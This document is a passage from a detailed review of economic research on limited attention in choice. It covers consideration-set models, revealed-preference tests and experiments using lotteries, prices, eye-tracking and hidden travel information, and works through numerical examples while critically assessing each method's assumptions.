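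This refutes attention overload only if everyone ranks the apartments the same way. If half the people prefer X and half prefer Y, each decoy could help its target by distracting people from the apartment they like better. The attraction experiments combined choices from people with different tastes, so their results don't refute it.

Attention overload also puts limits on how often a person considers each option. She must consider an option at least as often as she chooses it from the same menu or any longer one, and at most as often as she chooses it or something better from the same menu or any shorter one. In the salad example, she prefers salad to everything else and orders it 40% of the time from the full menu, so she considers it exactly 40% of the time. She considers curry between 30% and 50% of the time if it is her second choice, and between 30% and 100% of the time if it is her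 last.

Records of what a shop displayed can narrow the possibilities further. In Cheung and colleagues' model, options on display enter the consideration set with some fixed probability. If a shop highlights a customer's favorite product on 80% of her visits, but she buys it on only 20% of all visits, the display can have led her to consider it on at most a quarter of the visits when it was highlighted, because she would buy it whenever she considered it. In an experiment with induced values, the researcher could calculate this limit directly.

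Assuming the wrong restriction on attention can lead a researcher to infer the wrong preference. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a shopper who prefers product C to A and A to B. She does most of her searches on a site that lists B first, then A, then C, and she sees three products on her laptop, two on her tablet and one on her phone. She does the rest on another site, where she sees A and C together if both are available. Overall, she chooses A 50% of the time, C 35% and B 15%.

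Her choices from these three products and from each pair fit logit attention, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) tests this model with lotteries. An analyst who used it would conclude that she likes C least, although C is her favourite. An analyst who assumed monotonic attention instead would conclude that she prefers A to B, because A's share falls from 50% to 15% when B is unavailable, but couldn't tell where C ranks.

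### Prices instead of menus

Shops rarely offer every combination of their products, but prices change often. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses how people respond to prices to separate attention from preference.

Abaluck and Adams (2017), an earlier version of the paper, explains the idea with two insurance plans. A person stays in the default plan unless she pays attention, in which case she chooses the plan she prefers. If everyone paid attention and cared only about the difference in price, raising the default's price by $100 would have the same effect as cutting the rival's price by $100. But raising the default's price may also make people start paying attention, while someone who isn't paying attention won't notice a discount on the rival.

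Suppose 40% of people pay attention and half of them choose the rival over the default, giving the rival a 20% share. Cutting the rival's price by $100 raises the proportion of attentive people who choose it to 60%, so its share rises to 24%. Raising the default's price by $100 has the same effect on attentive people, but the rival's share rises to 30%. Since 30% is 1.25 times 24%, the share of people paying attention must have risen by the same factor, from 40% to 50%.

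For small price changes, let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of the default and the rival, x₀ and x₁ their prices, and μ the probability of paying attention, which depends on x₀. Then

∂s₁/∂x₀ − ∂s₀/∂x₁ = s₁ × ∂(log μ)/∂x₀.

The left side is zero if the default's price doesn't affect attention. Everything except μ comes from records of prices and choices, so an analyst can calculate the change in attention as a proportion of its current level. To find the level itself, the analyst must also assume that everyone would be attentive if the default became expensive enough.

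The method depends on several other assumptions:

- A dollar matters equally whichever product it is spent on.
- Prices are unrelated to unobserved tastes.
- People either keep the default or consider everything, or they consider each product with its own independent probability, which depends only on that product's features. A mixture of these patterns is also possible.

The method wouldn't work if the chance of considering each set of products could vary without restriction. Abaluck and Adams also warn that unequal responses could have other causes. For example, people may value the same feature more in one product than in another, or a price rise may affect how much they can afford. Abaluck and Adams add that equal responses don't prove full attention either, because some models in which attention takes effort also predict them.

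Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method in a laboratory, where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. Using only the final choices, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available. In the 2017 version, conventional models' errors in predicting how one good's price affected demand for another were 2.5 times as large as the method's. However, the experimenters decided which goods people could choose, so the results show that the method can recover consideration sets when its assumptions hold, but not that people's own attention follows those assumptions.

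The 2017 version also applies the method to hotel searches on Expedia, a travel website, which had randomised the order of the results. The estimates suggest that a hotel's position affected whether customers considered it but not how much they valued it. If the method separates attention from value correctly, this is evidence that customers did not take a high position as a sign of quality, since that should have made them value the hotel more. They may still have used position to decide which hotels were worth considering.

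In Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme, more than 90% of people keep the same plan from year to year. If they considered every plan, the cost of switching would have to be about $1,000 to $1,400 to explain this. Allowing for inattention reduces the estimate to between $0 and $300. The same choices therefore imply very different preferences depending on what the analyst assumes about attention.

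### What it takes to refute a theory

A theory of attention is testable only if it rules out some choices, and the experiment has to offer the menus where those choices could occur. An experimenter who offers only pairs of dishes can't refute attention filters, monotonic attention or attention overload. Even if a customer chooses curry over soup, soup over salad and salad over curry, she may have noticed only one dish each time. These three conditions limit how attention can change when the menu shrinks, but removing a dish from a pair leaves only one to choose.

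Testing every menu quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, calculate that five options form 26 menus of two or more, ten form 1,013, and fifteen form 32,752. Testing every menu is therefore realistic only in small experiments, such as one on modes of travel that *Attention Overload* re-analyses.

With very few options, however, a theory may be too easy to satisfy. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that attention filters can explain any choices among three options. With four options, attention filters can explain 324 of the 864 possible patterns of choice, counting patterns that differ only in the names of the options as one. Someone who chose once from each menu at random would therefore pass the test 37.5% of the time. Only one of the 864 patterns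 fits a fixed preference, so the same person would pass a test for a fixed preference about 0.1% of the time.

Even repeated choices may not distinguish monotonic attention from attention overload. If someone always chooses among the available options with equal probability, each option's share is a half in pairs and a third in menus of three. These shares never violate regularity, so they fit both models, however much data the experimenter collects. They don't fit independent consideration, because removing either of two options raises the other's share.

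A test can also be too strict for people who make occasional mistakes. Suppose a customer always chooses salad over curry, salad over soup, and curry over soup. Cattaneo and colleagues show that under monotonic attention, she can't sometimes choose curry and sometimes soup when all three are available. If an experimenter took the results literally, one careless order of curry and one of soup would refute the model. Experimenters therefore need to allow for errors and work out beforehand how often someone choosing at random would pass the test.

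### Passing on the observed menus only

De Clippel and Rozen show that when an experimenter offers only some of the menus, a false theory can pass a check of its conditions on those menus. In their example, whose options are relabelled here, a person chooses from six menus.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, D | D |
| D, E | E |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A |
| B, C, D | B |
| B, D, E | D |

A ranking of A, C, D, B, E seems to explain these choices. The analyst can assume that in each menu the decision maker considers only the option she chose and those ranked below it. These consideration sets satisfy the attention filter condition across all six menus.

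The trouble appears with a menu she never saw, B and C:

1. Removing C from {A, C, D} changes her choice from A to D, so she prefers A to C.
2. Removing B from {B, D, E} changes her choice from D to E, so she prefers D to B.
3. She chooses C from {A, B, C} although she prefers A, so she must have ignored A. Removing it shouldn't change anything, so she should choose C from {B, C}.
4. She chooses B from {B, C, D} although she prefers D, so she must have ignored D. Removing it shouldn't change anything either, so she should choose B from {B, C}.

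She can't choose both, so no attention filter can explain her behaviour, even though the six observed choices seemed to fit. Fixed preferences don't have this problem, because a ranking that explains the observed choices also gives a choice from every other menu.

De Clippel and Rozen's test avoids the mistake by looking for pairs of menus from which a person made different choices, although both chosen options were in both menus. The person must prefer one of her choices to something that was only in the menu she chose it from. Here {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} are such a pair, so she must prefer C to A or B to D, but steps 1 and 2 ruled out both. If a single ranking can satisfy every requirement of this kind, the choices fit an attention filter on all menus, including those the experimenter didn't offer.

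### Different processes with the same choices

Even a theory that passes a demanding test may not describe how people actually choose. Suppose a customer orders salad when the card lists salad and a burger. When the card also lists cake, she orders the burger. Offered only salad and cake, she takes the cake, and offered only the burger and cake, she takes the burger. At least three processes could lead to these choices:

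- **Limited attention:** She likes salad best, then the burger, then cake, but overlooks the salad whenever cake is on the card.
- **Shortlisting:** She rules out the salad when cake is available because cake is more filling, then picks the dish she likes best from what is left.
- **Temptation:** She considers everything, but resisting cake takes self-control. Ordering a salad instead would take too much, while ordering a burger is easier because it is also a treat.

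Carpentiere and Petralia prove that this overlap is systematic. One version of shortlisting explains exactly the same choices as a form of limited attention in which people ignore options that are too costly to examine. A general model of temptation matches a different form, in which only the best option a person considers and the worst option on the menu can affect her attention. The temptation model also explains the same choices as a model in which the most conspicuous option changes how a person values the others. *From bounded rationality to limited consideration* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2023), an earlier version of the work, shows that twelve theories of choice, including fixed preference, can all take the form of limited consideration.

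Final choices can still rule out some of these theories, because different forms of limited attention allow different patterns of choice. If a customer's choices don't fit shortlisting, they also don't fit the form of limited attention that allows the same choices. But if they fit, observing her choices from more menus can't show which of the two processes she uses.

The analyst may still learn something about her preferences. Carpentiere and Petralia show that at least one ranking always explains the choices under both a theory and its limited-attention counterpart. In the canteen example, the customer can prefer salad to the burger and the burger to cake under all three explanations. Which explanation is right matters more to a canteen that wants to sell more salad. Pointing out the salad could change her order if she had overlooked it, but not if she had seen it and couldn't resist the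 cake.

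## The same lotteries at three costs of understanding

An experimenter can also keep every option on the page and change how hard the options are to understand. Someone who evaluates every option correctly should choose the same one regardless of difficulty, but someone who skips options that look too hard to work out may choose differently.

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* with 2,135 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants made 12,297 choices in August and September 2018. The team published the study in 2023 as *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*. The figures here are from the June 2019 version, and the published abstract reports the same main conclusions.

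### Five lotteries and a default

Participants could take a default of 12 tokens for certain or choose from up to five lotteries. The top prize of 50 tokens was worth $2.

| Option | Possible payments in tokens | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 50 or 0, equally likely | 25 |
| Lottery 2 | 30 or 10, equally likely | 20 |
| Lottery 3 | 50, 30, 10 or 0, equally likely | 22.5 |
| Lottery 4 | 50 (25%), 48 (20%), 14 (15%) or 0 (40%) | 24.2 |
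| Lottery 5 | 48 (20%), 30 (25%), 14 (15%), 10 (25%) or 0 (15%) | 21.7 |
| Default | 12 for certain | 12 |

The researchers made the lotteries harder to understand by replacing each prize with a string of two-digit additions and subtractions. A prize of 30 tokens might appear as 45 − 27 + 12. The strings had a length of five in the high-cost condition, three in the medium and one in the low. The default always appeared as a plain number.

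The experiment used all 31 menus that can be formed from five lotteries, each with the default added, so a model could not pass merely because the menus that could contradict it were missing. Each participant saw either one menu of all five lotteries or two menus that split the five. For each menu, she chose first at the high cost, then at the medium cost and then at the low cost. The instructions didn't mention that the lotteries stayed the same across the three costs. The computer picked one of her choices at random and paid her for it. Average earnings were $1.09, including 25 cents for taking part.

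The default, 12 tokens, was preselected at the top of the list, and anyone who skipped a task received it. Understanding it took no arithmetic. If everyone prefers every lottery to 12 tokens, people take the default only when they have considered none of the lotteries, so the share of choices that go to the default measures how often that happens.

The default is "dominated", as Aguiar and colleagues call it, only for people who are not too averse to risk. Four of the lotteries can pay nothing, and Lottery 2 can pay as little as 10 tokens. If a person's satisfaction is the square root of her payment, the default gives her √12, or 3.46, and Lottery 1 gives her half of √50, or 3.54, so she only just prefers the lottery. Someone a little more cautious would prefer the 12 tokens. The researchers argue that their participants were not that cautious. For future work, they suggest a cleaner design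 in which every lottery beats the default whatever a person's attitude to risk. Raising the lowest prize in each lottery above 12 tokens would achieve this.

### What changed as the sums got longer

People took the default more often as the cost rose, and the increase was roughly linear. A taste for certainty can't explain this by itself, because a person who prefers 12 certain tokens to the lotteries should take the tokens at all three costs.

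Probably few people worked out every prize. The full menu contains 17 prizes, counting each lottery's prizes separately, and the average choice took 23 seconds. Choices took longer when the menu was larger or the sums were harder, but even twice the average time would have allowed less than three seconds per prize on the full menu.

The lotteries were in random order, but people were more likely to choose the one straight after the default, and this tendency grew with the cost of understanding the lotteries. Aguiar and colleagues note that people who consider only the first few lotteries would produce this pattern, and that satisficing could too.

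As the sums got longer, Lottery 1 became more popular, Lottery 4 stayed about the same, and the other three, including Lottery 2, became less popular. Lotteries 1 and 2 both have only two prizes to work out, so having few prizes may not explain Lottery 1's gain.

### How logit attention works

To explain such choices, the researchers used logit attention, a model that the economists Brady and Rehbeck proposed in 2016. Every possible consideration set D has a fixed weight w(D), which reflects how attractive and how easy to consider it is. The probability that a person considers exactly the lotteries in D when the menu is A is that set's share of the total weight:

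μ(D | A) = w(D) / Σ w(C), summed over every set C that can be formed from the lotteries in A, including the empty set.

Suppose the weights are 1 for considering neither of two lotteries, 3 for considering only Lottery 1, 2 for considering only Lottery 2 and 4 for considering both. The table shows what people consider from three menus.

| What she considers | Weight | Both lotteries on the menu | Only Lottery 1 on the menu | Only Lottery 2 on the menu |
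|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Only Lottery 1 | 3 | 30% | 75% | – |
| Only Lottery 2 | 2 | 20% | – | 67% |
| Both | 4 | 40% | – | – |

If three-quarters of people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, then 50% choose Lottery 2 when both are on the menu. These are the 20% who considered only Lottery 2 and three-quarters of the 40% who considered both. Another 40% choose Lottery 1, and 10% take the default.

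An analyst who sees only the choices can work backwards from the default:

1. Set the weight of considering neither lottery at 1. The total weight for a menu is then 1 divided by the default's share.
2. With only Lottery 1 available, the default's share is 25%, so the total is 4 and Lottery 1 has a weight of 3.
3. With only Lottery 2 available, the share is a third, so the total is 3 and Lottery 2 has a weight of 2.
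4. With both available, the share is 10% and the total is 10. Subtracting 1, 3 and 2 leaves 4 for considering both.
5. People who considered only Lottery 2 account for 20 of the 50 percentage points who chose it. The other 30 must come from the 40% who considered both, so three-quarters of people prefer Lottery 2.

This calculation can rule out the model. If 20% of people took the default when both lotteries were available, the total weight would be 5, and the weight on considering both would have to be −1, but weights can't be negative.

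Aguiar and colleagues compared logit attention with two other attention rules. One is Manzini and Mariotti's independent consideration, which would require a weight of 3 × 2 = 6 for considering both lotteries in this example. The other is random categorisation, in which a person thinks of a set of lotteries before seeing the menu and considers whichever of them are available. If Lottery 1 is removed from the menu, someone who had thought of both lotteries considers only Lottery 2, and someone who had thought only of Lottery 1 considers nothing. With the percentages in the table's "both lotteries" column, 60% of people would then consider Lottery 2, compared with 67% under logit attention.

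Both rules are special cases of random utility. Logit attention can violate regularity, so it can accommodate an attraction effect, for instance if people often consider only a target and its decoy.

### Testing each cost separately

To test an attention rule, the researchers first inferred the weights from the default's share in each menu and checked that none was negative, allowing for chance variation. They then calculated what people would have chosen if they had considered every lottery, and tested whether a random utility model could produce those choices. For the models of limited attention, they also required each person's ranking to fit expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. This cut the possible rankings of the five lotteries from 120 to 10.

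The table gives each model's p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a misfit at least as large as the one observed if the model were correct. By convention, researchers reject a model when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | High cost | Medium cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility, any rankings | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Random utility, expected utility only | below 0.002 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
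| Logit attention | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Independent consideration | 0.27 | – | 0.02 |
| Random categorisation | 0.42 | – | 0.02 |

Logit attention passed at every cost. Random utility with unrestricted rankings passed easily at the high and low costs. Aguiar and colleagues say it failed at the medium cost, but only by using a looser threshold of 0.10. They therefore didn't test the other two attention rules there, because both are special cases of random utility and fail whenever it does. Their evidence for an attraction effect at the medium cost depends on the same borderline result.

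The evidence against random utility is stronger when the data from all three costs are combined, and the researchers rejected the model on the combined data. Each person chose from the same menus at all three costs, so the combined shares are simple averages of the shares at each cost. If a random utility model fitted the choices at each cost, even with different tastes each time, a mixture of those tastes would fit the averages. This rejection therefore suggests that random utility fails at one or more of the costs, and that the separate tests had too little data to show it clearly. However, the combined sample contains several choices by each person, so it holds less independent information than 12,297 choices by different people would.

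Random utility failed at every cost of understanding when the researchers required preferences to follow expected utility. The lotteries were designed to make this test demanding. Lottery 3 is an equal mixture of Lotteries 1 and 2, so someone who follows expected utility must rank it between them. If she considers all three, she should never choose Lottery 3. Logit attention can explain such a choice if she overlooked whichever of the other two she likes better. But she may instead have considered all three and not followed expected utility, or made an arithmetic mistake.

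### One set of preferences for all three costs

Fitting the choices at each cost separately is a lenient test, because a model may need different preferences to fit each set. The people, lotteries and payments were the same at every cost, so a model that separates taste from attention should yield the same distribution of preferences throughout.

Random utility failed this test, with a p-value below 0.002. It treats the 12-token default as another option, so it can explain more people taking the default at the high cost only if more people like 12 tokens best. Under logit attention, the increase comes from people who considered none of the lotteries. That model passed with a p-value of 0.66, and the estimates suggest that attention changed with the cost.

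The comparison favours logit attention in one respect, because its weights could change with the cost and nothing in random utility could. At each cost there are 31 menus and 31 weights to estimate, so logit attention can match the default's share in every menu exactly unless a weight comes out negative. Only the choices among the lotteries test its account of preferences. A fairer comparison would use a random utility model that allows for more mistakes as the sums get longer.

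### Why passing is not enough

Four different models passed at the high cost, so passing can't establish which of them is right. Random utility had its highest p-value there, although that is where people had the most reason to skip lotteries. This can happen because several kinds of limited attention produce the same choices as random utility. An analyst with data from only one cost level might have concluded that people considered every option and that many of them preferred 12 tokens for certain.

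*Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (Allen, 2024) proves a related result for choices that depend on observed features such as prices. If those features vary only within limits, a common model of limited consideration and a standard model of full consideration can explain exactly the same choices.

A false model can also pass because the sample is too small. On average, people made about 130 choices from each menu at each cost. If 30% of people would choose a lottery, its share in a sample of that size could easily be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Departures from logit attention that change a lottery's share by less than 8 percentage points could be hard to detect.

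One pattern in the data may be such a departure. Under logit attention, adding lotteries to a menu can only reduce the default's share, because each added lottery increases the total weight. The default's share fell on average as menus grew. But one regression suggests that larger menus made people more likely to take the default at the medium and high costs, perhaps because a page full of sums discouraged them. The formal test did not find a significant conflict.

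### How many choices were suboptimal?

The best lottery depends on a person's tolerance for risk, so Aguiar and colleagues estimated the share of people who would have chosen differently if they had considered every lottery. It was 24% at the high cost, 17% at the medium cost and 4% at the low cost.

These estimates assume that logit attention is correct and that everyone follows expected utility, with a particular formula for how tolerance for risk depends on the size of the prizes. They also assume that anyone who takes the default considered nothing. If some people took it at the low cost because they wanted certainty, their choices were not mistakes, and the 4% is too high.

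The label "suboptimal" also doesn't account for the effort of doing the sums. Lottery 1 pays 13 tokens (52 cents) more than the default on average. But most people made six choices and were paid for only one, so finding Lottery 1 in any one task was worth about 9 cents on average. At the experiment's pay of roughly $15 an hour, that is about 20 seconds of work. Someone who looked at a page of long sums and took the default 12 tokens may have been using her time sensibly.

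### Practice, memory and mistakes

Everyone saw the versions in the same order, from hardest to easiest to understand. People had already seen the same lotteries twice when they reached the easiest version, and they might have remembered what they had worked out. Some of the fall from 24% to 4% could come from this repetition, although boredom would have had the opposite effect. People might also have stuck with their first choices to avoid thinking again, which would make difficulty appear to matter less than it does.

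People with two menus returned to the high cost for their fourth choice, with new lotteries, which partly tests whether general practice explained the improvement. If it did, they should have done better at the high cost the second time. This comparison would not detect memory of particular lotteries, since none appeared in both menus. An experimenter could rule that out by randomising the order of the costs or giving each person only one cost.

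Mistakes in arithmetic are a harder problem. These models of attention don't allow for them, so someone who works through all five lotteries but gets a sum wrong will look as if she overlooked the lottery she should have chosen. Longer sums cause more mistakes, so the estimates would show attention falling as the sums get longer even if everyone considered every lottery. Asking people to type in the value of each prize would help to separate mistakes from inattention, though it would also make them read lotteries they might have skipped.

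Arithmetic slips don't explain so easily why people turned to the default, since a slip is as likely to make a lottery look better as worse. Uncertainty might explain it, because a person who has half worked out a lottery may reasonably prefer 12 certain tokens to a gamble she isn't sure she understands. She has considered the lottery, but the sums have made it less attractive to her. The test of stable preferences assumes that the cost of understanding changes only which lotteries people consider, not how attractive they find them. Giving the default sums of its own would help to test this assumption. If people avoid lotteries because they are unsure of their arithmetic, they should then avoid the default for the same reason.

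### Using decision times instead of menus

Few shops vary their menus as thoroughly as this experiment did, but most online shops record how long customers take to choose. *Random Attention Span* (Wei, 2022) uses decision times to reanalyse the same lottery data, with a model that compares fast and slow decisions from one menu. Its main assumption, time monotonicity, is that the longer people take, the less likely they are to have confined their attention to any particular part of the menu.

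Suppose everyone prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 and these are the only options.

| Decision time | Considered only Lottery 1 | Considered only Lottery 2 | Considered both | Chose Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 20% | 10% | 70% | 80% |

People who take longer are more likely to have seen their favourite, so its share of choices should never fall as decision time increases. If Lottery 2's share rose between 10 and 30 seconds and then fell among people who took a minute, no ranking shared by everyone could explain the data.

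Wei also allows people to have different preferences, provided the mix is the same among fast and slow deciders. Attention may depend on preference, so a person who likes gambling can notice the riskiest lottery sooner. Aguiar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attention and preferences are independent.

The data did not reject the model. Its estimates of people's preferences were broadly similar to those from logit attention, even though one method relies on differences in time and the other on differences between menus. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods use the same participants and treat arithmetic mistakes as limited attention. One difference was that Wei found significantly more people who preferred a more complex lottery. If people seldom consider complicated lotteries, a liking for them may show up in slow decisions but not in quick ones.

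However, the assumption that fast and slow deciders have the same tastes may be wrong. Cautious people may read slowly and prefer safer lotteries. People who enjoy working out complicated gambles may take longer and choose them more often, which would make complex lotteries more popular among slow deciders even if everyone had considered the whole menu. An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning time limits at random instead of letting people decide how long to take.

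## Records of which options people inspected

Experimenters find out which options people inspect by tracking their eyes, or by hiding information about the options and recording what people open. They can't get this information from decision times. Researchers can use the records to check whether someone who didn't choose the best option ever saw it, and whether she stopped looking once she had found something good enough. The records are imperfect, because people glance at options they never seriously consider and choose familiar ones without checking them.

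### Snacks chosen in three seconds

Reutskaja and colleagues tracked the eyes of 41 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students, who had fasted for three hours, rated 70 familiar snacks from −5 to 5. They then chose from 75 displays of 4, 9 or 16 randomly placed snacks, with at most three seconds per display. At the end, the computer picked one display. Each student could eat the snack they had chosen from it, or lost $3 if they had not chosen in time.

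The researchers compared three models. In all of them, a student looks at snacks in an order unrelated to how much she likes them, then usually picks the best one she has seen. The models differ in when she stops looking:

- **Free search:** She looks at as many snacks as she can in the time.
- **Satisficing:** She stops at the first snack that reaches her reservation level, or when time runs out.
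- **Hybrid:** She may stop after any snack, and becomes more likely to do so as time passes and as the best snack so far gets better.

Eye movements can refute satisficing in two ways. Suppose a student satisfices with a reservation level of 3. If she chooses before time runs out, she should pick a snack she rated 3 or higher. If she goes back to a snack she has already seen and picks it, she should have rated it below 3, because otherwise she would have taken it the first time.

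When the students stopped searching was broadly consistent with the hybrid model, but not with free search or satisficing. The hybrid model had an advantage because it includes the other two as special cases, but the data still contradicted the predictions each of them made. Students were good at picking the best snack they had seen, and were no more likely to notice snacks they liked than other snacks, so when they missed their favourite, it was probably because they hadn't looked at it.

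Students also chose more often from the regions of the display where they looked first and most often. The snacks were placed randomly, so those in these regions were no better on average. Students may have chosen them because they missed the snacks elsewhere or because looking longer swayed them.

Students viewed a smaller share of the snacks as the display grew. Thomas, Molter and Krajbich found the same pattern in another eye-tracking study in 2021, where people inspected more options in larger menus but were less likely to inspect any particular one. This fits attention overload, the condition that an option gets no more attention when it has more competitors. With a three-second limit, the students were almost certain to satisfy this condition, because a student with time for six looks can see all four snacks in a small display but at most six of sixteen in a large one.

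### Travel options with hidden prices

Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Identification of Daily Travel Mode Preferences under Random Attention Allocation*, had 39 people each make 48 choices between ways of travelling. Each menu contained some, all or none of four travel modes, A to D, plus a default designed to be worse than any of them. Mode A was generally the fastest and most expensive. On average it cost about three times as much as B, the cheapest, but took less than a third of the time.

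The experimenters told people how the travel modes ranked on price and travel time, but people had to open each price or time to see the actual figure. Twenty-one people saw all 16 menus, and the other 18 saw only the 11 menus with at least two travel modes. Afterwards, everyone ranked the options. Thirty-seven people ranked the default last, and the other two ranked it above at least one travel mode.

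In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment. Each travel mode had two facts to open, its price and its travel time. The table shows what people opened, excluding the 63 choices in which the default was the only option.

| Travel modes on the menu | Choices | Facts opened per choice | Share of available facts opened | Opened nothing | Chose the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
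| 1 | 252 | 0.36 | 18% | 75% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 648 | 0.83 | 21% | 63% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 630 | 1.11 | 18% | 58% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 279 | 1.44 | 18% | 54% | 4.3% |

People opened more facts on larger menus, but roughly in proportion to the number available. Cattaneo and colleagues compared how often people inspected each mode in a menu with how often they inspected it in every smaller menu that included it. People inspected the mode more often in the larger menu in 43 of the 76 comparisons and less often in 33, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Unlike the eye-tracking studies, these records show no sign that options compete for inspection.

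The results differed when the researchers counted a mode as receiving attention if a person opened one of its facts or chose it. This measure was lower in the larger menu in 70 of the 76 comparisons, and 36 of those decreases were significant. Cattaneo and colleagues regard this as descriptive evidence that larger menus dilute attention, but not as a formal test.

The fall in this measure is weak evidence that attention fell, because the measure would fall even if people considered every option. Someone who likes B best and D second chooses D from a menu of A and D, but chooses B once it is added. If she opens nothing, the measure records attention to D only in the first menu, although she considered it in both. Also, 28 of the 76 comparisons start from a menu with only one travel mode. People chose that mode about 98% of the time, so the measure started close to its maximum and had little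 room to rise.

### One ranking for everyone

Wang and Zhu used the choices to test monotonic attention, which assumes that removing an option never makes people less likely to consider exactly a given set of the remaining options. They assumed that everyone shared one ranking and tested 11 candidates. Nine were the different rankings that the 37 people had reported, and the other two placed the default above at least one travel mode. The choices were consistent with monotonic attention under all nine reported rankings but under neither of the other two.

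The rejection of those two depends heavily on Wang and Zhu's extra assumption that when a menu has only two options, people consider one of them alone at most two-thirds of the time. If people choose an option more often than that, they must sometimes choose it after considering both, so they must prefer it. When offered one travel mode and the default, people chose the travel mode about 98% of the time, well above two-thirds.

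Attention overload ruled out even less. Cattaneo and colleagues tested all 24 rankings of the four travel modes, with the default last. Among the 21 people who saw every menu, all 24 rankings remained possible. Among the 37 people who ranked the default last, one test left 16 rankings possible and a more cautious test left all 24. Those 37 people reported nine different rankings, so they probably did not share one.

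### Separating preferences from attention with a list

Cattaneo and colleagues therefore developed a model in which different people can rank the same options differently. The model requires the options to be listed in a known order. A person starts at the top of the list, considers each option until she stops, and chooses the one she ranks highest among those she considered. She takes the default only if she considers none of them.

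The model also needs a rule for how likely she is to continue. Someone who has just read the first option is assumed to treat the rest of the list as if it were a new list. Her chance of reaching B on the list A, B is therefore her chance of starting that list multiplied by her chance of starting a list that contains only B. Let d be the share of people who take the default. Then

share who prefer B to A = share who choose B from {A, B} / ([1 − d(A, B)] × [1 − d(B)]).

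The bottom of the fraction is the share of people who reach B.

In an example adapted from *Attention Overload*, a canteen lists soup, curry and salad in that order. Ordering nothing is the default, and 20% of customers do so whichever dishes are on the menu.

| Card | Soup | Curry | Salad | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, curry, salad | 50.6% | 19.2% | 10.2% | 20% |
| Soup, curry | 60.8% | 19.2% | – | 20% |

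An analyst can work out what customers would order if they all read the whole card:

1. Customers order nothing only if they read nothing, so 80% of them start reading any card.
2. At each further dish, 80% of those still reading continue. On the full card, 80% of customers therefore reach the soup, 64% the curry and 51.2% the salad.
3. On the shorter card, customers order curry only if they reach it and prefer it to soup. Dividing 19.2% by 64% shows that 30% of customers prefer curry to soup.
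4. On the full card, customers order salad only if they reach it and like it best. Dividing 10.2% by 51.2% shows that about 20% like salad best.
5. Another 12.8% of customers stop after the curry. Since 30% of them prefer it to soup, they account for 3.8 of the 19.2 percentage points that curry receives. The other 15.4 points come from the 51.2% who read everything, so 30% like curry best. The remaining 50% like soup best.

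Twice as many customers like salad best as order it, because nearly half never read that far.

### Recovered and reported preferences

For the travel experiment, Cattaneo and colleagues treated A, B, C, D as the list order. The table compares the preferences they recovered from choices with the rankings people reported afterwards. It covers the 37 people who ranked the default last.

| Preference | Recovered from choices | Reported afterwards |
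|---|---|---|
| B over A | 76% | 78% |
| C over A | 78% | 86% |
| D over A | 80% | 81% |
| C over B | 54% | 54% |
| D over B | 42% | 43% |
| D over C | 37% | 27% |

The average gap was 3.9 percentage points and the largest was 9.9. Among the 20 of these people who saw every menu, the average gap was 3.8 points and the largest was 7.4. None of the gaps was statistically significant, but with so few people, fairly large errors could go undetected. For the preference for D over C, the data are consistent with the method's estimate being anywhere from 5 points too low to 25 points too high.

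The close match is also a weak test of the method's correction for attention, because there was little to correct. People took the default so rarely that, according to the model, about 98% of them would start reading a list containing only one travel mode. At that rate, the correction changes each of these figures by less than two percentage points. Counting how often people chose B over A, without correcting for attention, would give about 75% instead of 76%.

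The agreement is therefore mostly evidence that people's reports match their choices. They may match partly because people gave their rankings after making 48 choices, which they could remember. A harder test would use a task in which many more people take the default, such as one with a tight time limit.

The model also passed tests of its own restrictions, but these were not demanding either. Among the 21 people who saw every menu, the largest apparent violation was 17.5 percentage points, and the test could not distinguish even that from chance. The experiment produced 1,872 choices, but they came from only 39 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

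### If people stop because they like what they see

The method assumes that the point at which a person stops reading is unrelated to her preferences. A satisficer violates this assumption because she stops when she finds an option she likes.

Suppose 30% of customers prefer curry to soup, and 20% order nothing from any card. Of the customers who start reading, those who prefer soup stop at the soup, while those who prefer curry always read on. Curry then gets 30% of the 80% who start, or 24% of all customers. The method assumes that only 64% reach the curry, so its estimate of the share who prefer curry is 24% divided by 64%, or 37.5%.

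An experiment in *Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2024) suggests that this is a real problem. Its 621 participants, recruited online, chose from menus of money prizes written as arithmetic sums. A default prize appeared at the top as a plain number, and participants could press a button to uncover the other 1, 10, 15 or 20 prizes in a fixed order. They could stop at any point and take any prize they had uncovered. The experimenters told about half of them that each menu's prizes came from either a better or a worse distribution, so a run of low prizes was a reason to stop looking.

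People took the default more often when there were more alternatives. Most of this increase came from people who started searching but stopped before they found anything better. How likely people were to stop depended on how many prizes they had uncovered, the best prize so far, and what they could reasonably expect from the rest.

De Lara and Dean's experiment also shows that people can take a default after considering other options. Someone who had uncovered only low prizes was right to prefer the default to them. This is less of a problem for the travel data, where the default was worse than every travel mode.

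Cattaneo and colleagues also estimated preferences without assuming that stopping is unrelated to preference or that people treat the rest of a list as a new one. They could then set only lower limits. Anyone who chose B had already read A and so must prefer B, but someone who chose A may have done so because she never reached B. Allowing for sampling error, at least 52% of people prefer B to A and at least 16% prefer D to C, but either figure could be as high as 100%.

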